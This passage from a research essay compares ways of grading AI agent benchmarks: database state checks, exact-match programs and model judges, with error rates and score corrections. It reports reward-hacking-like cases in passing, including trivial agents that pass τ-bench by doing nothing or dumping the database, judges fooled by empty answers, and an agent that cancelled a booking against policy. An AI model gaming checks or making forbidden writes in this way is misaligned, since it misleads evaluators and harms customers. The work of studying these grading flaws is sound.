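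However, comparing everything makes the check sensitive to wording. In Microsoft's example, the simulated guest's preference reads "Away from elevators and ice machines", while the required entry begins "Quiet room". An agent that stored the guest's own words would fail unless the booking tool standardised the text. This is the same alias problem that affects answers, but in a database field. A designer can avoid it by having the tool offer a fixed list of requests. For the agent's reply, where wording has to stay free, ThinkingBox uses a model judge to check one narrow point, such as whether the reply says that the room preference depends on availability.

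AutomationBench, the software company Zapier's test of business workflows, checks many separate facts instead of the whole state. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it has nearly 12,000 checks, which are either objectives the agent must achieve or guardrails. A guardrail is a condition that holds at the start and must still hold at the end, for example that another customer's record is unchanged. Guardrails catch only the damage the designer anticipated, while comparing the whole state also catches unanticipated damage.

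### Three recent designs

*E-Bench* automates most of the work of writing end states. Researchers at Tencent built three synthetic databases modelled on the company's products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Claude Opus 4.7 explored a copy of each database with full access, chose a change and made it. It then described the change as a user might request it, for example by referring to "the unavailable songs in my favorites" without listing them. The agent under test has only the product's ordinary tools, so it has to find those songs itself.

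The answer key is the recorded difference between the database before and after the change. Three models then attempted each task with full access, and the researchers kept the task only if at least two made changes consistent with the key. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.7, which had also written the tasks, so a task could be kept when only one other model matched the key. The researchers have not released the tasks, to prevent developers from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the keys.

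The 323 tasks change 24.9 rows on average, and the largest changes 221. A run gets no partial credit. Tasks in the meeting planner change about 48 rows on average, and an agent that got each row right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 48-row change only 62% of the time.

ThinkingBox has 507 workflows in retail, car insurance, travel, banking and consulting. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every workflow and sorted the failed runs by cause. On average across the models, 77.5% of failures began with a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made the wrong change. In 2.5%, the agent looked things up but never attempted the change, as in the quiet-room story.

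*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses real software and has 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools. In one task, the agent has to find students' homework in an email inbox, run each Python file and enter a mark of 10 or 0 in the course software Canvas. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. The designers host Canvas and the email server themselves, because on the live services they would have to register an account for every student and reset every account before each run.

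Each Toolathlon task has its own checking script. Some scripts compare the result with a stored end state. Others fetch current information and work out the required result at grading time, as in a task about Nvidia's shareholders.

The best model in the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6% of its attempts. In June 2026 the designers released Toolathlon-Verified, after people had reviewed the prompts, keys and scripts. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 80.6% on this version. Some of the improvement may come from the corrected tasks.

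All three benchmarks repeat each task from the same starting state, which makes reliability measurable. The table shows a leading model's results on each.

| Benchmark and runs per task | Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Bench, 3 runs | Kimi-K3 | 73.79% | 87.62% | 58.82% |
| ThinkingBox, 20 runs | GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
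| Toolathlon-Verified, 3 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |

Succeeding 20 times in a row is much harder than succeeding three times, so the last column is not comparable between ThinkingBox and the other two benchmarks. Within a benchmark, that column can distinguish models with similar average scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both scored about 38% on ThinkingBox. Opus solved 13.81% of the tasks every time and Kimi only 3.16%, although Kimi solved more tasks at least once. A company that lets an agent change bookings without supervision would probably prefer Opus.

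In a version of E-Bench that lets the agent run code, Claude Opus 4.8 led with an average of 81.11% and solved 68.66% of the tasks on all three runs. The percentages for this version fit a set of 284 tasks better than the full 323, so code execution may not explain the whole improvement.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives AutomationBench scores for newer models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 second at 51.4%. Claude Opus 5 had scored 26.0% in July 2026. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not interchangeable. The earlier Claude Fable 5 got 48.6% in the version run by Artificial Analysis but 17.4% on Zapier's private tasks.

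### A grader that ran half the time

A state check uses a program to compare two sets of records. Other code decides when that program runs and what it compares, and mistakes in that code can change a ranking, so the check can be less objective than it looks.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found such a mistake on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two agent programs, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

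The gap came from how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, and in those runs the grader didn't compare the databases. HAL recorded them with a score of zero, the same as a failure. The grader had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and only 51% of Generalist's.

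Liu corrected the scores without rerunning the agents, by replaying the tool calls from their archived logs on a fresh database and applying τ-bench's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two tied overall.

Leaving out the ungraded runs would also have produced a wrong score, because the runs that ended formally were not a representative sample. Generalist passed about 59% of the runs that the grader reached (30% out of 51%) but, by Liu's regrading, about 27% of the others.

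The correction shows that the original comparison was unfair, but the resulting tie is weaker evidence that the two programs are equally good. Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, and an agent passes those by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks this way. On tasks that require a write, Generalist rose by less, from 28% to 33%. All 23 runs behind that rise made the required write, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, often by a few points, and the data are too sparse to confirm gaps that small.

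The replay step caused a different problem in the same archive. τ-bench runs the reference actions in the same software environment as the agent's actions, and the environment records both in one list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution. The scores were unaffected, but anyone who studied these trajectories or trained a model on them would have attributed the grader's actions to the agent. Replaying the reference actions in a separate environment avoids this.

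Liu also rescored old τ²-bench runs with newer versions of the grading software. For four telecom files, the software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software finished without reporting an error.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems in their archive within five weeks and now describe Generalist's scores as a lower bound. Liu's main recommendation, which takes little work, is to publish every score with the share of runs that the grader reached. A reader who saw "30% correct, 51% graded" would know that something was wrong.

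Toolathlon has a milder version of the same problem. Its leaderboard counts a run as a failure if the software produced no trajectory, which happened in 11 of 324 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 of 324 for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's own scores differ from the leaderboard's by about three points, and it attributes the gap to these runs. That gap is larger than the 0.7-point difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests.

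### Whether a model judge can replace the state check

A state check needs a reference solution, which a company doesn't have for a real customer's request. Companies therefore often have a model judge read the conversation instead. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether the two methods give the same verdicts. The study covers 2,160 runs by two OpenAI models on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, and it grades every run in four ways:

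- τ²-bench's own state check
- a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, that reads the conversation and the tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy added to its instructions
- a simple program that compares whether the task calls for a write with whether one occurred

The judge without the policy agreed with the state check on 56.2% of the runs, only slightly more than the 53.4% that a grader passing every run would have achieved. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and failed only 17 of those that the state check passed. Overall, it passed about 96% of the runs. It also gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs, but that consistency is easy to achieve for a grader that passes nearly every run.

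Im and a second person labelled a sample of 120 runs to find out which grader was right. In 11 of these, the agent had made a forbidden write. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

The judge passed all 11 forbidden writes, with or without the policy. The main experiment had shortened long transcripts, but the judge without the policy still passed 10 when it was given the full text. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 without the policy. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

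The state check and the simple program also caught all 11, but the definition of a forbidden write almost guaranteed this. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the reference solution contained no writes, which is what the simple program tests. An unwanted write also normally leaves the database in a different state. The cases are therefore a fair test of only the judges, and 11 is a small sample.

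A broader comparison measured how often each method agreed with human annotators on whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly. Weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, agreement was 81.8% for the state check, 76.6% for the simple program and 58.4% for the judge. Measured against the human labels, the state check wrongly passed 7.0% of all runs and wrongly failed 11.2%. It had the highest agreement of the four methods, but its lead over the simple program was not statistically significant.

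A false fail can occur when the designer overlooks a legitimate solution. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic on an airline task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark's correct answer was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which Anthropic considers legitimate. A state check that requires an untouched booking would fail this run even though the customer got the new flights within the rules.

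### Which tasks suit a state check

A state check works best when the agent changes records that the designer can reset and the request allows only one correct end state. Refunds, bookings and calendar entries often meet both conditions. If several results are acceptable, the designer can narrow the request, just as with a numeric question. "Book a meeting room for tomorrow" might allow dozens of end states, while E-Bench tasks specify things like the earliest slot that works for everyone.

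For lookups and calculations, checking the answer works better. These tasks change nothing, so a state check can't distinguish an agent that found the right figure from one that did no work. Checking the answer also works on the open web, which benchmark designers can't reset.

Some tasks need a check of both the agent's answer and the state it leaves behind. If a customer asks how much a refund would be before accepting it, a grader can compare the quoted amount with an answer key and then check that the same amount appears in the refund record. The state check is then partly numeric too, so the designer again has to decide whether a one-cent difference matters.

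State checks usually take more work to build. Mialon and colleagues needed about two hours of annotator time per GAIA question. For Toolathlon, Li and colleagues report four to six hours to build each task and about five more for each round of checking, or roughly 1,000 hours for all 108 tasks with one round. In E-Bench, most of the work goes into the databases and tools, and each set then supports about 100 tasks written and tested by models. This approach suits a designer who needs many tasks on the same product much better than one who wants to cover 32 applications.

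Im's simple program takes far less work to set up because the designer only has to record whether each type of request should lead to a write. It can catch a forbidden cancellation, but not a refund of the wrong amount. It caught 24 of the 53 runs in which the annotators judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent had made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

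## How often graders fail right answers and pass wrong ones

The case for numeric answers rests on the testable claim that graders make fewer mistakes with numbers than with text. The evidence is mostly indirect, because much of it comes from benchmarks and datasets that mix answer types.

### ToolComp's two sets of scores

Nath and colleagues graded the same ToolComp answers twice, once by exact match and once with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table shows eight of the 16 models, with each model's rank among all 16 in brackets.

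| Model | Judge | Exact match | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61.83% (1) | 38.92% (6) | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 58.68% (2) | 43.52% (1) | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 58.44% (3) | 40.60% (4) | 17.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.03% (4) | 42.92% (3) | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.61% (5) | 40.11% (5) | 17.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, August 2024 | 56.61% (6) | 43.22% (2) | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 | 45.89% (11) | 38.45% (7) | 7.4 |
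| Command R+ | 26.13% (15) | 0.00% (16) | 26.1 |

Nath and colleagues inspected the answers that passed the judge but failed exact match, and concluded that all of them were correct but formatted differently. Across all 16 models, the average score was 46.6% with the judge and 32.8% with exact match. If they are right, exact match failed about 30% of the correct answers overall, 37% of o1-preview's, and 26% of those from the August version of GPT-4o.

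That estimate is probably somewhat too high. The judge accepts numbers within 10% of the answer key, so if the program's tolerance was tighter, some of the disagreements should come from slightly wrong numbers rather than bad formatting. The inspection also covered only answers the graders disagreed on, so it could not find any that both had graded wrongly.

By exact match, o1-preview drops out of the top five. The bottom four models are the same under both graders, although the last two swap places. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way, and o1-preview is only 4.6 points behind the leader by exact match, so its sixth place could be chance. The order of the top six is too close to call under either grader. But exact match clearly lowered o1-preview's score more than the August GPT-4o's. With the change of grader, o1-preview had about 111 fewer of its 485 answers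 marked correct, and GPT-4o had about 74 fewer. That gap is roughly three times its standard error if the losses are independent.

Nath and colleagues ran the second grading partly to check that GPT-4 Turbo did not favour models from its own developer. Scores for OpenAI's six models drop by 15.0 points on average, and scores for the other ten drop by 13.1. Without the two extreme cases, o1-preview and Command R+, the averages are 13.5 and 11.7. The difference is small, and a model with more correct answers can lose more points, so there is no sign of strong favouritism.

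Neither set of scores is split by answer type, so they can't show whether the program struggled more with numbers or with names. The program failed every answer Command R+ gave, even to questions whose key was a single number, while the judge accepted about 127 of those answers. Nicknames and alternative spellings missing from the answer key can't explain a score of zero. The model more likely put every answer in a form the program couldn't read, such as a full sentence. Asking for a number makes little difference if the program can't find it in the reply.

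Whether these were false fails depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a stated format as a real failure. ToolComp's instructions asked for only the final answer, so by that standard Command R+'s score of zero is correct. Nath and colleagues wanted to measure tool use, and for that purpose the judge's 26.13% is the better estimate.

### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

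Zhu and colleagues turned their two kinds of validity into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven failed at least one check of outcome validity, which concerns whether the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved. These are the checks that apply to answers:

- **Matching the whole answer:** the grader accepts equivalent expressions and copes with redundant words.
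- **Searching the reply for the key:** the grader notices negation, such as "not", and rejects a reply that lists every possible answer. The key is also too complex to guess.
- **Model judge:** the designers have evidence of the judge's accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people. The judge also resists attempts to manipulate it.
- **Final answer to a reasoning task:** the question specifies the format, and guessing is unlikely to succeed.

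The detailed reports show that GAIA, Cybench and MLE-bench passed every check of outcome validity that applied to them. GAIA and Cybench, a set of security challenges, are also the only two of the ten benchmarks that grade solely by matching a final answer. This is some support for short answers in a fixed format, but little for numeric answers in particular, because GAIA mixes numbers with text and Cybench agents usually have to find a hidden string of characters.

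The two also had fewer ways to fail, because only two checks applied to each, compared with eight for τ-bench and ten for WebArena, which combine several grading methods. A grader can pass every check and still make mistakes. GAIA's scorer would fail "1,200 dollars" when the answer key is 1200, but the auditors gave it full marks because the question states the format.

τ-bench shows how a numeric key can make grading worse. In some of its tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a required piece of text, which can be as short as "4". That character also appears in "14" and in "2024", so an agent can pass without meaning to answer 4. A long name would be much harder to include by accident.

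Zhu and colleagues tested this weakness with an agent that outputs the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Their do-nothing agent had already passed 38% and 6%, so listing everything added only 2 points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks, though they attribute the full 40% airline overestimate to it. An agent running GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than either of these agents.

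The auditors estimate that weak grading inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. The program that searched for the key ignored the rest of the reply, and the judge accepted an empty reply when the key was "N/A". In their summary, the auditors criticise the designers for using a judge without validating it, but in the detailed report they credit them with measuring its accuracy.

One WebArena task produced a false pass even though its key was a number. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the key was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the judge passed it. A program that compared 45, 8 or 53 with the key would have marked the answer wrong.

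The auditors also recommend reporting statistical uncertainty and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks, only MLE-bench reported uncertainty and only GAIA reported a trivial agent's score. Running a trivial agent takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the problem in τ-bench before release.

### Answer checkers in mathematics

Researchers have studied answer-checking programs closely because developers also use them to train models on mathematics problems. Hugging Face's Math-Verify, a widely used checker, can recognise many equivalent formulas. According to Zhu and colleagues, its developers found that checkers with hidden assumptions about the answer's format underestimated performance by 5.3%.

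Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three such programs with several model judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two answers to each problem from a pool of four models, for 8,000 answers in all. GPT-4o decided which answers were equivalent to the key. To check its decisions, two people graded 1,000 answers, 200 of them from a fifth dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

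The table shows results for the strongest of the four models, averaged over the mathematics datasets.

| Checker | Right answers it failed | Wrong answers among those it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Verl's checker (program) | 14% | Under 1% |
| Qwen-Math (program) | 8% | Under 1% |
| Math-Verify (program) | 7% | About 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general model as judge) | 7% | About 1% |
| general-verifier (model trained as a judge) | 3% | About 1% |
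| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 1% | About 1% |

Almost all of the programs' mistakes were false fails. Huang and colleagues highlight an average of 14%, but that is the weakest program's figure. The last row combines a program with a judge that sees only the answers the program has failed. This removes most of the false fails and adds few false passes. A benchmark designer could easily copy this arrangement, which needs far fewer model calls than judging every answer.

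The programs did much worse on the fifth dataset, where they failed 42% to 65% of the right answers, with Math-Verify failing 53%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more diverse and less structured answers. They also found that false fails became more common as the models being graded got stronger, since only the stronger models solved the problems with complicated answers. A benchmark that grades by program could therefore underestimate the strongest models the most.

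*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller comparison that relied partly on human judgment. Verl's version of the original MATH checker produced more false passes and more false fails than the better programs, which fits poorly with the near-perfect record in the table. The developers preferred Math-Verify but warn that it can still misgrade unusual formats and problems with several answers. The second warning supports asking for one number instead of a list.

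### False passes by judges and programs

The last column of the table may make judges look safer than they are. When most answers are right, even a lenient judge passes few wrong ones, because there are few to pass. To measure a judge's leniency, researchers need the share of wrong answers that it passes.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges separately on answers that Math-Verify had marked wrong, about 17% of which were actually right. Qwen2.5-7B failed 49% of these right answers, and its reported accuracy implies that it passed roughly 2% of the wrong ones. The trained judge, general-verifier, failed 14% of the right answers and passed an estimated 2% of the wrong ones.

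Other judges have done far worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, reports that Cai and colleagues found 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails for a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A program produced no false passes and 10.4% false fails. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges lean towards accepting answers, but they also describe a reward model, trained to score answers, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of right ones. Because error rates differ so much between model judges, a designer has to measure them for the judge that the benchmark will use.

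Judges are also less accurate on hard items. In one of two test sets called VerifyBench, accuracy fell by about 20 points for general-purpose judges and by 8 for the best systems. Using a panel helps less when the judges make similar mistakes. In another study in the survey, the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

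Judges can also accept replies that contain no real answer, which is especially harmful in training. Larger judges are not reliably less prone to this, and Huang and colleagues found that a judge they had trained to be more accurate became easier to fool.

Grading programs also make mistakes, many of which depend on their settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Xin constructed these rewrites as a test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a checker fails ordinary answers. But they show that naming the software is not enough for someone else to reproduce a score.

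The same audit found a false pass that affects only numeric answers. One checker accepted an answer that was off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or larger, as a relative tolerance of 0.01% would. That tolerance is harmless for an estimate of Japan's population but a serious fault in a counting problem. It would also accept the $2,000 misreading in TreasuryQA Bench.

### How grading errors change a score

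The effect on a benchmark score depends on both kinds of error. Let s be the share of tasks the agent really gets right, f the share of right answers that the grader fails, and p the share of wrong answers that it passes. The measured score m is then:

m = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p = p + (1 − f − p)s

The table applies Cai and colleagues' error rates to three imaginary agents, assuming that the rates are the same for each.

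| Really right | Score from the program (f = 10.4%, p = 0) | Score from the judge (f = 16.2%, p = 33.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

The judge's score for the best agent is closer to the true score than the program's is, but only because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. For the weakest agent, the judge's score is more than twice the true one. The judge also makes agents harder to tell apart, because it shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 5, while the program shrinks it to 9. The sum of f and p is therefore what matters to a designer who mainly wants to rank agents. For someone deciding whether an agent is good enough to use, false passes are usually worse than false fails.

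If f and p are known, a designer can correct the score:

s = (m − p) / (1 − f − p)

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent, which is doubtful. If ToolComp's judge was right, exact match failed 37% of o1-preview's correct answers but only 16% of GPT-4's. No single value of f would correct both scores, and such differences can change a ranking.

Published error rates are also easy to misread. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers turned out to be right. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, not of all right answers. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the checker fails 63 of those right answers (7%) and all 100 wrong ones. Then 39% of the rejected answers are right. If the model got only half the questions right, the same checker would fail 35 right answers and 500 wrong ones, so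 only 7% of its rejections would be mistakes.

### What this implies for numbers and text

Many of the answers in the mathematics results are formulas, so the results do not measure errors on plain numbers. A program wrongly failed an expanded formula for the number of ways to choose four items from n, where the key used the shorthand symbol. In another case the key was π/4 and the answer was 45°, which is the same angle. Huang and colleagues also mention that programs have difficulty matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

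Stating the unit would prevent most such failures in a tool-use benchmark. With a suitable tolerance as well, a good grading program should reject well under 7% of right numbers. This estimate is inferred from the causes of the failures, not measured, and it assumes that the agent follows the format, which Command R+ evidently did not.

For names, the closest figure in the earlier evidence is from HotpotQA, where exact match had wrongly rejected 29% of the failed runs that Yao and colleagues sampled. Like the 38.5% above, this is a share of rejections, so it can't be compared with the 7%. Huang and colleagues' data imply that about 17% of Math-Verify's rejections were mistakes. The 29% falls between 17% and 38.5%, so these figures don't show an advantage for either type of answer. The agents, questions and programs also differed.

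When a program does the grading, there is still a fairly strong case for numeric answers, because names can have aliases that the program must also accept. The remaining risk with numbers is mostly that wrong answers pass because the tolerance is too loose or because the grader searches the reply for a short number, and the designer controls both.

Using a model as the judge removes much of this advantage. Judges passed wrong numbers on WebArena and TreasuryQA Bench, which suggests that they may even be less reliable with numbers than with names, but neither result comes from testing the same judge on both.

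### An experiment with paired questions

A direct test would compare numbers and text on the same agents' work. The GAIA question about NASA astronauts suggests how, because its solution produces both a surname and a number of minutes. An experimenter could write a few hundred questions like this and split each into two versions, one asking for the name and the other for the number. The test would then have five steps:

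1. **Run the agents.** Each agent works on the shared part of a question until it has finished using its tools. The experimenter saves the trajectory at that point.
2. **Collect two answers.** From separate copies of the saved trajectory, the agent gives the number in one and the name in the other. Neither answer can influence the other, and both rest on the same research.
3. **Label the answers.** Two people decide whether each answer is right, without seeing any grader's verdict. They record separately whether it follows the requested format.
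4. **Grade the answers.** Every answer goes to an exact-match program, to a more forgiving program and to several model judges. The forgiving program has a tolerance for numbers and a list of accepted forms for names.
5. **Report the errors.** For each grader, the experimenter reports false fails and false passes separately for numbers and names, with the cause of each error.

The people in step 3 should check the original sources as well as the key. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were right. Some keys were incomplete, and in other cases the grading program had missed an equivalent answer. Without this check, the experiment would count mistakes in the key as grader errors.

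Recording the format separately would settle the disagreement over Command R+. Readers who expect agents to follow instructions could count a badly formatted answer as wrong, while those interested only in tool use could count it as right. The two scores might well differ. If most of the correct numeric answers marked wrong come from agents that ignore the format, a clearer prompt could fix them, whereas a missing alias has to be fixed in the grader.

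The wrong answers have to come from real agents, because invented errors would make graders look better than they are. A program or a judge can easily reject a random number, but agents tend to make plausible mistakes, such as taking the figure for the neighbouring year.

The experiment would need about 300 right answers of each type to distinguish a false-fail rate of 7% from one of 14%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, treating the two groups as independent. False passes are rarer, and even if a grader passes none of 300 wrong answers, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 1%. An agent that is right half the time would need about 600 questions to produce 300 right answers and 300 wrong ones.

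Running the agent repeatedly on fewer questions would save little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight attempts per problem in which the checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a problem. At that correlation, eight attempts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, because a checker that misgrades an answer format once tends to misgrade it again.

To make the results reproducible, the experimenter should publish the graders' versions and settings, the rules for extracting answers, and all the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi recommend much the same for studies of training, and also recommend reporting separate rates for failing right answers and passing wrong ones.

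ToolComp could provide a partial answer sooner. Nath and colleagues planned to release the full benchmark by the end of 2026. Anyone with the questions could sort the answer keys into numbers, text, dates and lists, run a few current models and compare the two graders within each group. This would be weaker evidence than the paired experiment because the groups would contain different questions, but it would show whether the answers that exact match rejects are mostly numbers, names or lists.

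## Whether a right answer shows sound tool use

An agent can reach the right answer by guessing it, remembering it, copying it from a web page or making two mistakes that cancel each other out. Even a perfectly accurate grader will pass these runs if it checks only the final answer. Designers can make such runs rarer by choosing what kind of answer to ask for, or they can grade the steps as well.

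### Guessing

How often guessing works depends on the type of answer. In the table, the chance rate is the share of tasks that random guessing would get right. The last column gives the score of an agent that solves 30% of the tasks and guesses on the rest.

| Answer type | Chance rate | Score of an agent that solves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | 65% |
| One of four options | 1 in 4 | 47.5% |
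| Single digit | 1 in 10 | 37% |
| Three-digit number | 1 in 900 | 30.1% |
| 20-digit number | Practically zero | 30% |

If k is the share of tasks the agent solves, g the chance rate and p the observed score, then p = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives a correction for guessing:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

The correction makes a clear difference to The Amazing Agent Race, whose answers are single digits. The best score on its 800 linear tasks was 37.2%, for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4:

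k = (0.372 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.302

So the agent solved about 30% of the tasks if it guessed at random on every other one.

That assumption may not hold, because an agent that fails usually submits the result of a faulty calculation rather than a random digit. Whether that result matches the key depends on the fault. Some tasks take the remainder after division by ten, so an answer that is off by 100 still matches but one that is off by 1 doesn't. Others use the digital root, found by adding up the digits repeatedly until only one is left. Swapping two digits doesn't change the digital root, so 161 and 116 both give 8. Near misses are common. Kim and colleagues found that in 20.5% of one agent's runs, at least 80% of the intermediate values were right but the final digit was wrong.

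Other runs submit nothing at all. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that reasons at length before acting, scored 3.1% on the linear tasks. Kim and colleagues describe this as barely above the random baseline of 10%, but it is well below it, and the correction gives an impossible −7.7%. The model ran out of time and wrote an answer in only 5% of its runs. If a is the share of runs with an answer, the correction becomes:

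k = (p − ag) / (1 − g) = (0.031 − 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.029

Nearly all of its few correct answers therefore probably came from solving the task rather than guessing. Claude Code probably solved between 30% and 37% of tasks. The share is 30% if every run that failed to solve its task still had a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right answer, and 37% if none had any chance.

Keeping the last four digits instead of one would cut the chance of guessing the right answer to 1 in 10,000. For tasks that use the remainder after division by ten, it would not make the answer more sensitive to a change of 1.

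### Where agents in The Amazing Agent Race went wrong

Kim and colleagues report three measures for each run: whether the final digit was right, what share of the required Wikipedia pages the agent opened, and for what share of the required tool chains it called all the expected tools. They then sort failures by cause:

- **Navigation error:** the agent opened fewer than half of the required pages.
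- **Tool error:** it opened at least half of the pages but completed fewer than half of the tool chains.
- **Computation error:** it managed at least half of both and still got the wrong digit.

Agents made navigation errors in 27% to 52% of trials and tool errors in less than 17%. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of pages they reached fell from 88.7% to 37.1%, and the share of tool chains they completed fell from 83.6% to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents use tools well but navigate poorly.

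There is good evidence that agents navigate poorly, but weaker evidence that they use tools well. A run with both navigation and tool errors counts only as a navigation error, so tool errors are undercounted. The tool measure also checks which tools the agent called but not what inputs it gave them. On one very hard task, an agent opened 1 of the 14 required pages, applied the expected tools to the wrong places and scored 100% for tool use. On tasks where Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 scored at least 80% for both pages and tools, it still got the right digit on only 50.3% of the linear tasks and 31.7% of the branching ones, so its inputs or arithmetic were often wrong.

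The page measure has the opposite weakness, because it can count good work as a failure. On the branching tasks, 45% to 58% of correct answers came from runs that opened fewer than 30% of the required pages. Lucky guesses can't explain them all, since guessing on every task would succeed only 10% of the time, and these correct runs made up at least 14% of all trials. One agent solved a 35-stop task after opening about 1 of 11 pages.

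Whether that is a false pass depends on what the task is for. An agent that recognises a town from its description and looks up the elevation directly has used its tools sensibly, but it has skipped the navigation the benchmark is meant to test. If such runs count as failures, accuracy on the branching tasks drops from 31% to between 14% and 17%. Kim and colleagues call this barely above the random baseline, but the comparison is unfair to the agents because a random guesser opens no pages and would score zero under the same rule.

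### Answers from memory

An agent can also skip the search because it already knows the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by taking away all the tools. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 did best on BrowseComp, solving 44.5% of the questions. BrowseComp's answers are mostly names that would be nearly impossible to guess blindly, so the model must have learned many relevant facts in training, and possibly some of the answers.

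A model that can recall an answer doesn't always use it when it searches, so 44.5% shouldn't be subtracted from the model's ordinary score. The researchers also gave models a search engine over a fixed collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools but only 6.2% with this search engine. The misleading documents apparently led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

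The researchers then wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort for both. This is fairly strong evidence that memory contributes to BrowseComp scores. But the new questions only temporarily prevent models from answering from memory, since later models can learn the same facts in training.

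A correct numeric answer is better evidence of tool use if nobody has published the number. A model may remember the area of Texas, but it is unlikely to have seen how many square inches larger Texas is than Washington on an imaginary map. It can still recall both areas and calculate the difference without tools, as GPT-4o presumably did on some HuskyQA questions. Multiverse Math avoids this problem by changing the rules of arithmetic, but a benchmark about real places can't change their areas. The practical alternative is to run every agent once without tools and publish that score next to the main one.

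### Leaked answer keys

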